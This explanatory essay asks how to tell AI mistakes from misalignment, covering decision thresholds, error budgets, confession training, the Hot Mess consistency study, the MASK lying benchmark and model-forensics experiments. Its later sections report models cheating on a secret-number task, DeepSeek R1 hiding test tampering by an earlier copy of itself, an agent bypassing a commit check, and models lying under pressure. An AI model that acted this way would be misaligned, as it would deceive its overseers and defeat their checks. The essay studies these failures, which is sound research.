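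However, almost every error has some cause in training. The coding agent learned from 500 examples that old folders are disposable, a rule its developers wouldn't endorse. If we take the definition literally, deleting "old_runs" was misalignment, even though the agent meant no harm and the fact it lacked was about the backup server. One could even blame the grid agent's ignorance on training that never taught it to read maintenance records. Shah and colleagues say that their groups overlap and don't cover everything, so it is better to treat the two kinds of reason as a guide to remedies than as a strict test.

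"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves mistakes out of scope. It argues that a mistake involves no adversary, so standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. It adds that these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though partly because "severe" is a very high bar. To reduce AI mistakes and their harm, it recommends improving the system's capabilities, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that verify the safety of its actions, and deploying it in stages.

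This is plausible for a single grid agent. The comparison with humans is weaker for a model that runs as thousands of copies, because the copies can all make the same mistake at once, which human operators rarely do.

### When the right answer is somewhere in the model

Hallucinations are hard to classify as either mistakes or misalignment. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The dates may have been wrong because the model lacked the correct one, but it gave them because it has a habit of guessing when it could abstain.

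*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, argues that many apparently stupid errors come from what a system has learned to pursue. Its example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot anyone wearing a hat because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats. Better aim would make the second kind of drone more dangerous. The post also attributes hallucinations, and many cases of coding agents deleting important files, to misalignment. The models were able to say "I don't know" or leave the files alone, but training had rewarded other behavior.

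A commenter objects that the post doesn't explain why an ordinary software bug, or any other departure from ideal behaviour, wouldn't count as misalignment. The commenter thinks the concept was useful because it described a new kind of failure, in which a machine behaves as though it were hostile. The objection has some force, because a model that guesses birthdays and a model that works against its developers may both need retraining, but only the second is likely to resist it.

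Researchers can try to find out what a model knew with a probe, a simple program trained to read information from the model's internal activity. The table shows how they might interpret a model's wrong answer about a birthday.

| What the probe detects | What the model writes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the right date nor any doubt | A wrong date | A mistake |
| Doubt, but not the right date | A wrong date, with no warning | A habit of guessing |
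| The right date | A wrong date | The model failed to use the date or withheld it |

In the last case, the probe can't show whether the model made a mistake. Information can be present in a network without affecting the answer, much as a person can know a name and be unable to recall it. A model that failed to retrieve the date made a mistake, but one that retrieved it and deliberately wrote a different date is misaligned. The blog post states that patterns related to lying become active when models hallucinate, but it cites no evidence for this. Even if that's true, the patterns might reflect doubt about the answer rather than an intention to deceive.

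### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes its alignment target as the Model Spec. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) listed "execution errors" and "misaligned goals" as separate risks. Execution errors included giving the wrong dose of a medication. Misaligned goals included misunderstanding a task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the current version, released on 29 October 2026, combines these two previously separate risks under "failures originating with GPT". He would have preferred to keep them separate. But the old categories didn't separate bad aims from honest errors, so the change matters less than it might seem. For example, a model that deletes the files on a desktop because it misread the request has made a mistake, but OpenAI had listed this under misaligned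 goals.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the Spec models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, and should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The word "foreseeable" suggests that OpenAI judges a model by the information available to it, not by hindsight.

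When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should ask or state its assumption instead of deciding silently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Many such changes are innocent, but they are also a common sign of fraud, and a payment can be hard to recover. The article adds that the model should make its errors and risks visible and shouldn't evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

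Under another rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it seems to be in a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. For example, if an agent knows that a folder is an only copy worth 1,000 but is 99% sure that the whole disk is a simulation, deleting the folder still has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

Mowshowitz regrets another change that allows users to override the Spec's default on controlling side effects. A developer using the agent could therefore tell it to ignore what else it deletes. That is reasonable on a disk only she uses, but less so on one that holds a colleague's work.

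The Spec also warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Taken strictly, this would require the coding agent to ask about every folder, which OpenAI can't intend, since the agent in its own example pays ordinary bills without asking. The published accounts of the Spec give no figure for how likely or how serious an error must be before the model should ask. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

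### When to ask before deleting

We can calculate a threshold for the disk-space case. Suppose that losing a needed folder costs 1,000, deleting an unneeded one costs nothing, and asking costs 1 and always gets the right answer. If p is the chance that somebody needs the folder, the agent should delete it without asking when

1,000 × p < 1

or when p is below 1 in 1,000. If asking takes a minute of the developer's time, these figures value a needed folder at 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours of work.

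If p is 1 in 2,000, deleting has an expected loss of 0.5, half the loss from asking. But over a million such choices, the agent will destroy about 500 folders that somebody needed, losing about 8,300 hours of work. Asking every time would cause 16,700 hours of interruptions. The information available justifies each deletion, and deleting without asking is the better policy.

The people who lost their folders could still object that each of them lost 17 hours of work to save other people a minute each. Adding up the losses leaves out who bears them. A developer who thinks the distribution matters can assign a higher loss to deleting a needed folder, which lowers the threshold for asking.

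Some precautions are worth taking only at scale. Suppose a system that keeps deleted folders on another machine for a month would cost 10,000. It wouldn't be worth building to protect one folder with an expected loss of 0.5. But over a million deletions it could prevent up to 500,000 in losses, so under Learned Hand's formula the company running the agent would have to build it. If the company didn't, it failed to take the care it owed, even though the agent may have taken enough care in each of the 500 cases.

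The threshold also depends on having a good estimate of p. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that p is 1 in 2,000, but there is a 1% chance that it has misunderstood how the team names its folders, in which case p is 1 in 10. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0015

so the agent should ask. Two-thirds of the risk comes from the 1% chance that it has misunderstood.

Every copy of the agent would probably share that misunderstanding. In an extreme case, there is a 1-in-2,000 chance that a shared assumption is false, and if it is, all million folders are needed. The expected loss is still 500 folders, but the agents will almost certainly lose none, with a small chance of losing them all. A company that could easily survive losing 500 folders might not survive losing a million. If so, the total harm is greater than the sum of the harms from losing each folder alone, and the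 agents should ask even when the probability of a mistake is lower. Testing the assumption on a few folders before all the copies act on it would also help.

When errors are independent, developers get some warning. At an error rate of 1 in 2,000, about five people will have lost a folder after the first 10,000 deletions. In a 2021 post, *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano described settings in which any small set of decisions has little effect. A system's average behaviour matters instead, over periods longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the true error rate were 1 in 100, and retraining took as long as 10,000 deletions, users would lose about 100 folders before the developers fixed the problem.

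Christiano's condition fails if a single decision can lead into a trap, or if every copy acts on the same false assumption before anyone notices. The threshold rule also becomes unreliable when the possible loss is very large, because it then depends on probabilities too small for anyone to check. Evaluators need about 3/p error-free trials to be 95% confident that an error rate is below p. The table still assumes a loss of 1 for asking.

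| Loss from an error | Act without asking if the risk is below | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet in use. For the largest losses, a target can't safely rely on the agent's own estimate of the risk. A fixed rule, such as always asking first, will sometimes waste time, but it doesn't require anyone to know whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

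### What a target could require

The simplest clause would forbid all errors, and the strongest objection to it is that it encourages agents to refuse tasks and hide their mistakes. The coding agent can be sure of never deleting a needed folder only if it deletes nothing, or if it asks every time and relies on the answers. Any penalty for reported errors encourages agents to hide them.

Absolute rules work better when they apply to actions the agent can always avoid. An agent can always obey "never delete a folder without first copying it to another machine", but obeying "never lose anything that somebody needs" depends on facts it may not have. A target can also forbid deliberate harm without exception, because none of the proofs about unavoidable error implies that an agent must destroy a folder it knows to be the only copy.

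Another option is an error budget, an agreed amount of failure. Engineers already use these for online services. For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes a month. The coding agent's budget might be one needed folder per 2,000 deletions, with a much smaller allowance for wrong payments. The agent would then have less reason to refuse work or hide errors, and developers could check its estimates. If the agent predicted that a million deletions would destroy 500 needed folders, but they destroyed 2,000, developers would know that its estimates were too low.

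The main objection is that a budget counts harms regardless of cause, so a misaligned agent could hide deliberate harm within it. If the agent loses an average of 500 folders by accident, the standard deviation is about 22. Suppose it also destroys 30 on purpose, bringing the total to 530. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high about 9% of the time, so the count would be weak evidence of sabotage. A budget is therefore useful for monitoring a whole system, but the agent's target also needs a rule against deliberate harm.

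A target could instead set duties of care, which describe how the agent should act when it is uncertain. The agent would have to look for information when that takes little effort, stay calibrated, prefer reversible steps, and report and repair any harm it causes. In the full-disk case, the agent would read the backup log and say how sure it was that nobody needed "old_runs". It might then compress the folder or move it to another machine, rather than to the recycle bin, which wouldn't free any space. Afterwards it would list what it had changed.

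These duties distinguish an agent that relied on a corrupt backup from one that never checked, even though both lost the same data. Evaluators can also test whether an agent meets them by using disks that contain nothing valuable. They are therefore the best basis for a target's treatment of mistakes, and much of what OpenAI asks of its models consists of such duties.

However, an agent could learn to appear careful without being careful. If graders reward visible checks, it may run a check and ignore the result. It may also ask for approval so often that the developer starts approving requests without reading them. If she reads only half of them, asking prevents half of the losses, so asking is worthwhile only when p is above 1 in 500, twice the earlier threshold.

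Graders can partly solve this by looking at what the agent does with the information. They can test whether it keeps the folder when the log shows no backup, and whether its stated probabilities are calibrated. These tests make care harder to fake, but they take more work than counting checks, and they don't establish how much care is enough in a situation nobody foresaw.

### Training models to admit faults

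Training a model to report its mistakes is difficult when silence earns more reward than an admission. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to remove this incentive by training a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate "confession" about whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated on a task could admit it without losing reward.

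In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed after breaking its instructions. That rate would be about 91% if the model broke its instructions in half the cases, but only 56% if it broke them in a tenth.

Like just culture in hospitals, the method separates reporting a fault from being punished for it. It could fail in the same way if developers later used the confessions to decide which answers to penalise, because the model would again benefit from staying silent. A confession also reveals misconduct without preventing it. Graders can reward only the honesty they can verify, so a misaligned model might learn to confess only to what they could have found anyway.

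The strongest objection to a duty to report is that a model can't report a fault it hasn't noticed. Even an honest agent has nothing to confess if it wrongly believes "old_runs" has a good backup. The duty would therefore work better if it covered what the agent did and assumed, as well as what it thinks it did wrong. If the agent reported that it had deleted "old_runs" because of the folder's name, without looking for a backup, the colleague might be able to recover the data before other programs overwrote it.

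## What patterns of error reveal about their cause

Because an agent's confessions may be incomplete, evaluators often have to work from its behaviour alone. Even a record of what the agent would do in every possible situation doesn't show which actions are mistakes and which serve its aims.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for an observer who tries to learn what people want from what they do. The paper describes an agent, which need not be human, as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the agent's skills, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

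### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose a coding agent deletes every folder with "old" in its name, whether or not the folder has a backup. The table gives four explanations, and keeping a folder has a value of 0 in each.

| Explanation | Value of deleting a backed-up folder | Value of deleting an only copy | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, odd goal | +1 | +1 | The best action |
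| Perfect anti-planner, opposite goal | −1 | −1 | The worst action |
| Flawed planner, ordinary goal | +1 | −1 | The action that would be best if the folder had a backup |
| Flawed anti-planner, reversed ordinary goal | −1 | +1 | The action that would be worst if the folder had a backup |

The deletions could come from a perfect planner with an odd goal, in which case the agent is misaligned, or from a flawed planner with an ordinary goal, in which case it made a mistake. Both explanations predict exactly the same deletions. Any other goal also fits the record of deletions, because the planner might ignore its goal and always delete.

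More observations alone can't show whether an agent deleted files by mistake. Suppose an agent has deleted the only copies of some files, but keeps such copies once evaluators display the backup log on its screen. The change suggests that it made the earlier deletions out of ignorance, but a perfect planner would behave the same way if it valued keeping sole copies when the log is on the screen and deleting them when it isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so no further test of behaviour could settle the question without some added assumption.

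The choice of explanation still matters, even though all four predict the same behavior from this agent, because they make different predictions about a better planner given the same goal. With the ordinary goal, a better planner would stop deleting sole copies, while with the odd goal it would find more of them to delete. An assistant that tries to serve the agent's goal also runs a serious risk, because whatever it does, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible regret under some goal that fits the record.

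### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

A preference for simple hypotheses lets ordinary learners escape the no-free-lunch theorems when the world has simple patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't help an observer find an agent's goal. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward function.

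Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the agent's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The odd goal is barely longer than that program, because it adds only an instruction to give a value of 1 to whatever the program would do. If the behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe and the extra instruction takes 100, the odd goal with a perfect planner takes about 10,100 bits. This combination is therefore always close to the simplest explanation.

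An ordinary explanation also has to specify which actions are errors and how large the errors are. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would have to include such details. If each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, one that is 100 bits longer than another starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. Data can't change this ratio, because both explanations fit all the data equally well.

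Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and it is less convincing for simple agents. In the table, the ordinary goal is about as short as the odd one. Their proof does cover the reversed explanations. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants to protect only copies from one that wants to destroy them.

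They also considered other ways to measure simplicity. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't exclude the odd explanations. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex excludes the standard odd explanations, but not mixtures that use one in some situations and another elsewhere. The right explanation would be the shortest in a suitably designed programming language, but designing that language would require already knowing the right explanation.

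### What an evaluator has to assume

To get further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. Observation alone can't supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, so when a friend misses her train, they don't usually conclude that she wanted to miss it. It is less clear whether the same assumptions suit AI systems.

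An observer who assumes something about how an agent chooses its actions can infer part of the agent's goal but not all of it. A common assumption is that the agent is "noisily rational", meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. If such an agent keeps a certain kind of folder 90% of the time and deletes it 10% of the time, the value of keeping must exceed the value of deleting by ln 9, or about 2.2. The observer can't tell whether the two values are 2.2 and 0 or 102.2 and 100, but this doesn't matter because the agent prefers the same action either way. The observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching an agent in enough different environments, if the agent plans perfectly.

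The same assumption gives the wrong answer about an agent with a systematic blind spot. If the agent deletes 90% of the files that have no other copy because it never reads the backup log, the formula implies that it values destroying them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that avoids some of these errors by inferring an agent's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. They also describe a later method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the agent's behaviour. Both methods can recover a plausible goal only if the agent's real biases are among those the method allows for.

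Researchers can also look inside the agent. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is *below* 50%, because Alice wants to flatter Bob by letting him win. Both programs call, but anyone who could read Alice's program would see which goal she had. They would have to know, though, that a variable named "chance of winning" really represented that chance. The variables inside a neural network have no names, so researchers must first work out what they represent.

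### Measuring whether errors are consistent

Another approach is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails the same way each time. This assumes that an agent with a stable wrong aim would fail consistently.

The idea comes from a blog post by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who observed that people who fear a superintelligent AI pursuing the wrong goal assume it would be "supercoherent", although humans are intelligent and still behave like "a hot mess". In a small survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, since it consists of eleven people's impressions.

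Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency directly. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The squared bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and the variance measures how much its attempts differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if none is.

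For programming tasks, each test of the model's code counted as 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. If a test fails in a share e of attempts, its error is e, its squared bias is e² and its variance is e(1 − e). Two agents can therefore fail equally often overall but differ greatly in bias and variance, depending on how their failures are spread across tests.

| Pattern of failures | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
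|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tenth of the tests fail on every attempt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Every test fails on a tenth of the attempts | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten different sets three times each.

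Their most robust finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained the pattern. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the shorter ones. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

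Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. As the models grew, squared bias fell at a similar rate at every level of difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the general knowledge test, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become less consistent on that test's hardest questions.

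In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million adjustable parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Like voting, averaging several answers reduces only the inconsistent part of the error. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini, using 320 answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If variance and bias were equal at first, averaging 32 answers would reduce error-incoherence from 50% to about 3%.

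Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a wrong goal. On their blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They still worry about goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which could produce consistent failures.

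### Why inconsistency doesn't rule out a bad aim

The study drew heavy criticism on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a bad aim. The smallest networks in the controlled experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the program they were imitating, and nobody would call them misaligned.

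The objection is correct, and it applies to ordinary mistakes too. The coding agent that learned to treat old folders as disposable will delete "old_runs" on every attempt, but the cause is a misconception. A co-author of the study replied that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a particular way, and that a lack of ability could cause one. That definition is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it leaves open whether to correct the agent's information or its aims.

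A stable aim can also produce inconsistent behaviour. One commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, so a perfect player's actions would vary widely. Such variation could mislead an evaluator. Suppose an agent deliberately breaks a particular test on one attempt in a hundred, to make detection harder. Under the formula for programming tasks, the error-incoherence for that test is 1 − 0.01, or 99%, although every failure was intentional.

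The author answered that a deceptive agent would show bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that its developers don't want. This is true if evaluators measure that outcome and the agent pursues it on most attempts. An agent that behaves well during tests and causes harm only afterwards would meet neither condition.

RobertM also objected that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. Suppose a model starts with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10. If these fall to 0.01 and 0.03, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. If bias stays the same and variance rises to 0.30, error-incoherence also rises to 75%, but the total error has doubled. The author accepted that the measure shows only the proportions of each kind of error, but argued that inconsistent failures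 would still be less dangerous because different copies of a model wouldn't pursue the same wrong goal.

After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to clarify that they measured the makeup of errors, not their frequency. The post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". In another reply, the team acknowledged that parts of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The measure compares separate attempts, so it doesn't show whether the errors within one attempt are related. Rahman and colleagues found that errors within an attempt cluster strongly, so an agent could go wrong in a different direction on each attempt and still follow that direction until the attempt ends.

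Critics have also questioned the finding about longer reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The experiment that compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question can't rule this out. A commenter on RobertM's post argued that the result was obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes without causing more misalignment. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean more inconsistency. The error-incoherence of a single test equals 1 − e, so it falls when the test fails more often.

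Even a truly inconsistent error can have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of an earlier instruction, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has the relevant information but weighs it badly. The post predicts that lost instructions are the most common cause in long tasks, but gives no measurements. To test for this cause, it proposes changing the situation by repeating the instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the error disappears.

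Variation in an agent's failures between attempts is therefore some evidence against a fixed aim that it pursues every time, but not against one that it pursues rarely or only when unobserved. The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, so their more capable successors may fail differently.

### Testing for lies separately from errors

Evaluators can learn more from a false statement if they know what the model believed when it made it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer to a neutral question with what it says under pressure. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and the model makes it in order to be believed.

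Each of the test's 1,500 examples concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking it to write publicity for an organisation that would benefit. Separate prompts ask about the fact neutrally. A model that says 9% both times is wrong but honest, while one that says 11.4% when asked neutrally and 4% in the publicity has lied.

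The researchers ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. If the answers disagree, the researchers record that the tested model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie. They also avoid prompts that present new evidence, because these might change the model's mind.

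Researchers tested 30 models and listed figures for ten of them. Among those ten, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Someone who measured only whether the models' statements were true could therefore have mistaken greater knowledge for greater honesty.

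Two checks support the method. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases classified as honest or lying.

The best models now lie much less often on this test. Scale Labs' *MASK* ranking measures honesty as the percentage of 500 private examples in which a model doesn't lie. The top score is 96.3%, compared with 60.1% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Scale AI's September 2025 *MASK* ranking already had a top score of 96.1%, so there has been little room for improvement since.

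These scores make models look more honest than they are when they take a clear position. Scale Labs reports that models evade the question or have no clear belief in about 25% to 35% of examples, and these all count towards the honesty score. If these examples are excluded, the top model lies in 5% to 6% of the remaining cases, and the GPT-4o version in 53% to 61%. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *The MASK Benchmark* proposed a score like this, which compares only honest answers with lies. Small differences between the best models may also mean little, because the automated method disagreed with the human labels in 13.6% of the validation examples, several times the top model's rate of lying.

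Newer models aren't always more honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, gives scores of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is newer still, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

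That result also shows why a lie isn't necessarily misalignment. If the company using a model tells it to deny a product's defect, a model that complies is aligned with its operator by Christiano's definition, even though it deceives the customer. Whether it is misaligned in the sense used here depends on whether its developers intended it to obey such instructions. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios and don't check for it separately, so some models may treat a prompt as role-play.

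MASK identifies lies by relying on the normative assumption that models say what they believe when nobody gives them a reason not to. This is plausible for questions about poverty rates, but less safe for questions about a model's own aims or abilities, because a misaligned model might have a reason to lie even when the question is neutral. If it then told the same lie under pressure, the benchmark would record an honest error.

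## Experiments that change the situation to find the cause

MASK can miss a model that lies consistently. Investigators can often learn more by putting a copy of a model back into the situation where it misbehaved, changing one thing, and seeing whether it repeats the behavior.

Changing the situation is the main method of model forensics, the investigation of why a model took a harmful or suspicious action, to decide whether it was a mistake or misalignment. *Model Incrimination* (2026) tries the method on six test cases, and a companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, explains why the cause matters. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors its actions. If it was only trying to make the system faster, a filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around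 the filter, and its developers will need stronger and more expensive protections.

### From a hypothesis to a test

Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, for possible explanations of its behavior. They then change one feature of the prompt or environment, chosen so that the explanations predict different results.

Suppose the agent that deleted "old_runs" had written "this folder is old, so nobody needs it". It may not have known that the folder had no backup, or it may have given the colleague's work no weight. Investigators could restore a snapshot of the disk and run the agent 100 times as before and 100 times with the backup log in its prompt. If deletions fell from 80 to 5, ignorance would be the better explanation. If they fell only to 78, the agent either didn't take in the log or didn't care. Armstrong and Mindermann proved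 that a strange enough goal would fit any of these results, so investigators have to assume that such goals are unlikely.

Investigators can also restart a run partway through and see how often it ends the same way. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) did this with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to find a secret number from "higher" and "lower" hints that were right only 70% of the time, but the program's code revealed which file held the number. The model cheated by reading the file in 76.8% of runs. Restarts from different points showed that the outcome depended heavily on the first few paragraphs of reasoning. The model cheated in 65% of runs continued from one opening paragraph and 38% of those continued from another. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a model is generally inclined to do.

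Since nobody can directly observe why a model acted, *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments. In an example from Singh and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 took an easy maths test and then had to report anything suspicious about it. During the test it found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself that had made the questions easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs.

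R1's reasoning contained a surprising explanation: it was the same model as the note's author, so it should stand by the author's decision. Three further results supported this:

- When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, R1 concealed the tampering in only 7.4% of runs. Other models changed much less.
- R1 might simply have trusted the employee less, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (17% for the employee's and 12% for its own).
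- When the researchers made R1 rewrite every sentence that appealed to its shared identity with the author, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33%.

R1 could also identify the note as something to report. When the earlier copy had tampered with the test just for fun, R1 concealed this in only one of 86 runs. The investigation therefore found a disposition to deceive, though one that nobody had been looking for.

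### How each step can mislead

The reasons a model gives most often may not be the ones that most affect its behavior. In another of these experiments, Moonshot's later model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. It came across a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and in 65% of runs it added a warning to the email. When the model had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every run, and ethics in 84%. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate of warnings by 30 percentage points, to 35%, while removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by only about 10 points.

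Investigators still need the chain of thought. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even a monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about a model wouldn't replace the chain of thought, because investigators would have to think of the right question. For example, few people would have asked whether R1 was being loyal to an earlier copy of itself.

An edit can also change more than the investigator intended. Singh and colleagues presented the secret-number task to Kimi K2 Thinking as a casual game to find out whether the pressure of being assessed made it cheat. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%, but the model also began to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The effect of the pressure may therefore have been larger than the 20-point drop.

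Stronger causes can also hide weaker ones. In the email experiment, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden only lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 59%. Once the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that the country hardly mattered.

A third difficulty is that the model may suspect it is being tested. Singh and colleagues distinguish between a model that only notices that the situation seems artificial and one that works out what the test is measuring and can adjust its behaviour to suit. Kimi K2.5 added warnings at about the same rate whether or not it had written that the email might be a test. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

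Better simulations help only partly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, the Claude models tested couldn't reliably distinguish real tasks run in the simulation from real use. But when asked, they could still tell alignment tests from ordinary work by the tasks themselves.

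Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Google's Gemini models sometimes believe a scenario is a puzzle or a simulation without consequences, and then do things they might otherwise avoid. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, applied these methods to a real attempted attack and found that such a belief can also be wrong.

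### A model that avoided a tedious repair

The most detailed example in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* separates whether a model broke its instructions on purpose from whether it knew that the user would object.

Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and then save a small change of its own. The check prevented anyone from saving changes while the library contained a certain kind of error. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the model's change. The model could fix them all or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

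The model went around the check less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly, as expected if it was avoiding effort. That result would also fit a model that found long repairs too difficult, though the remarks about work suggest reluctance. The model might also have misunderstood the task and thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes have given that answer when asked what another agent ought to do in the same position, but it never did.

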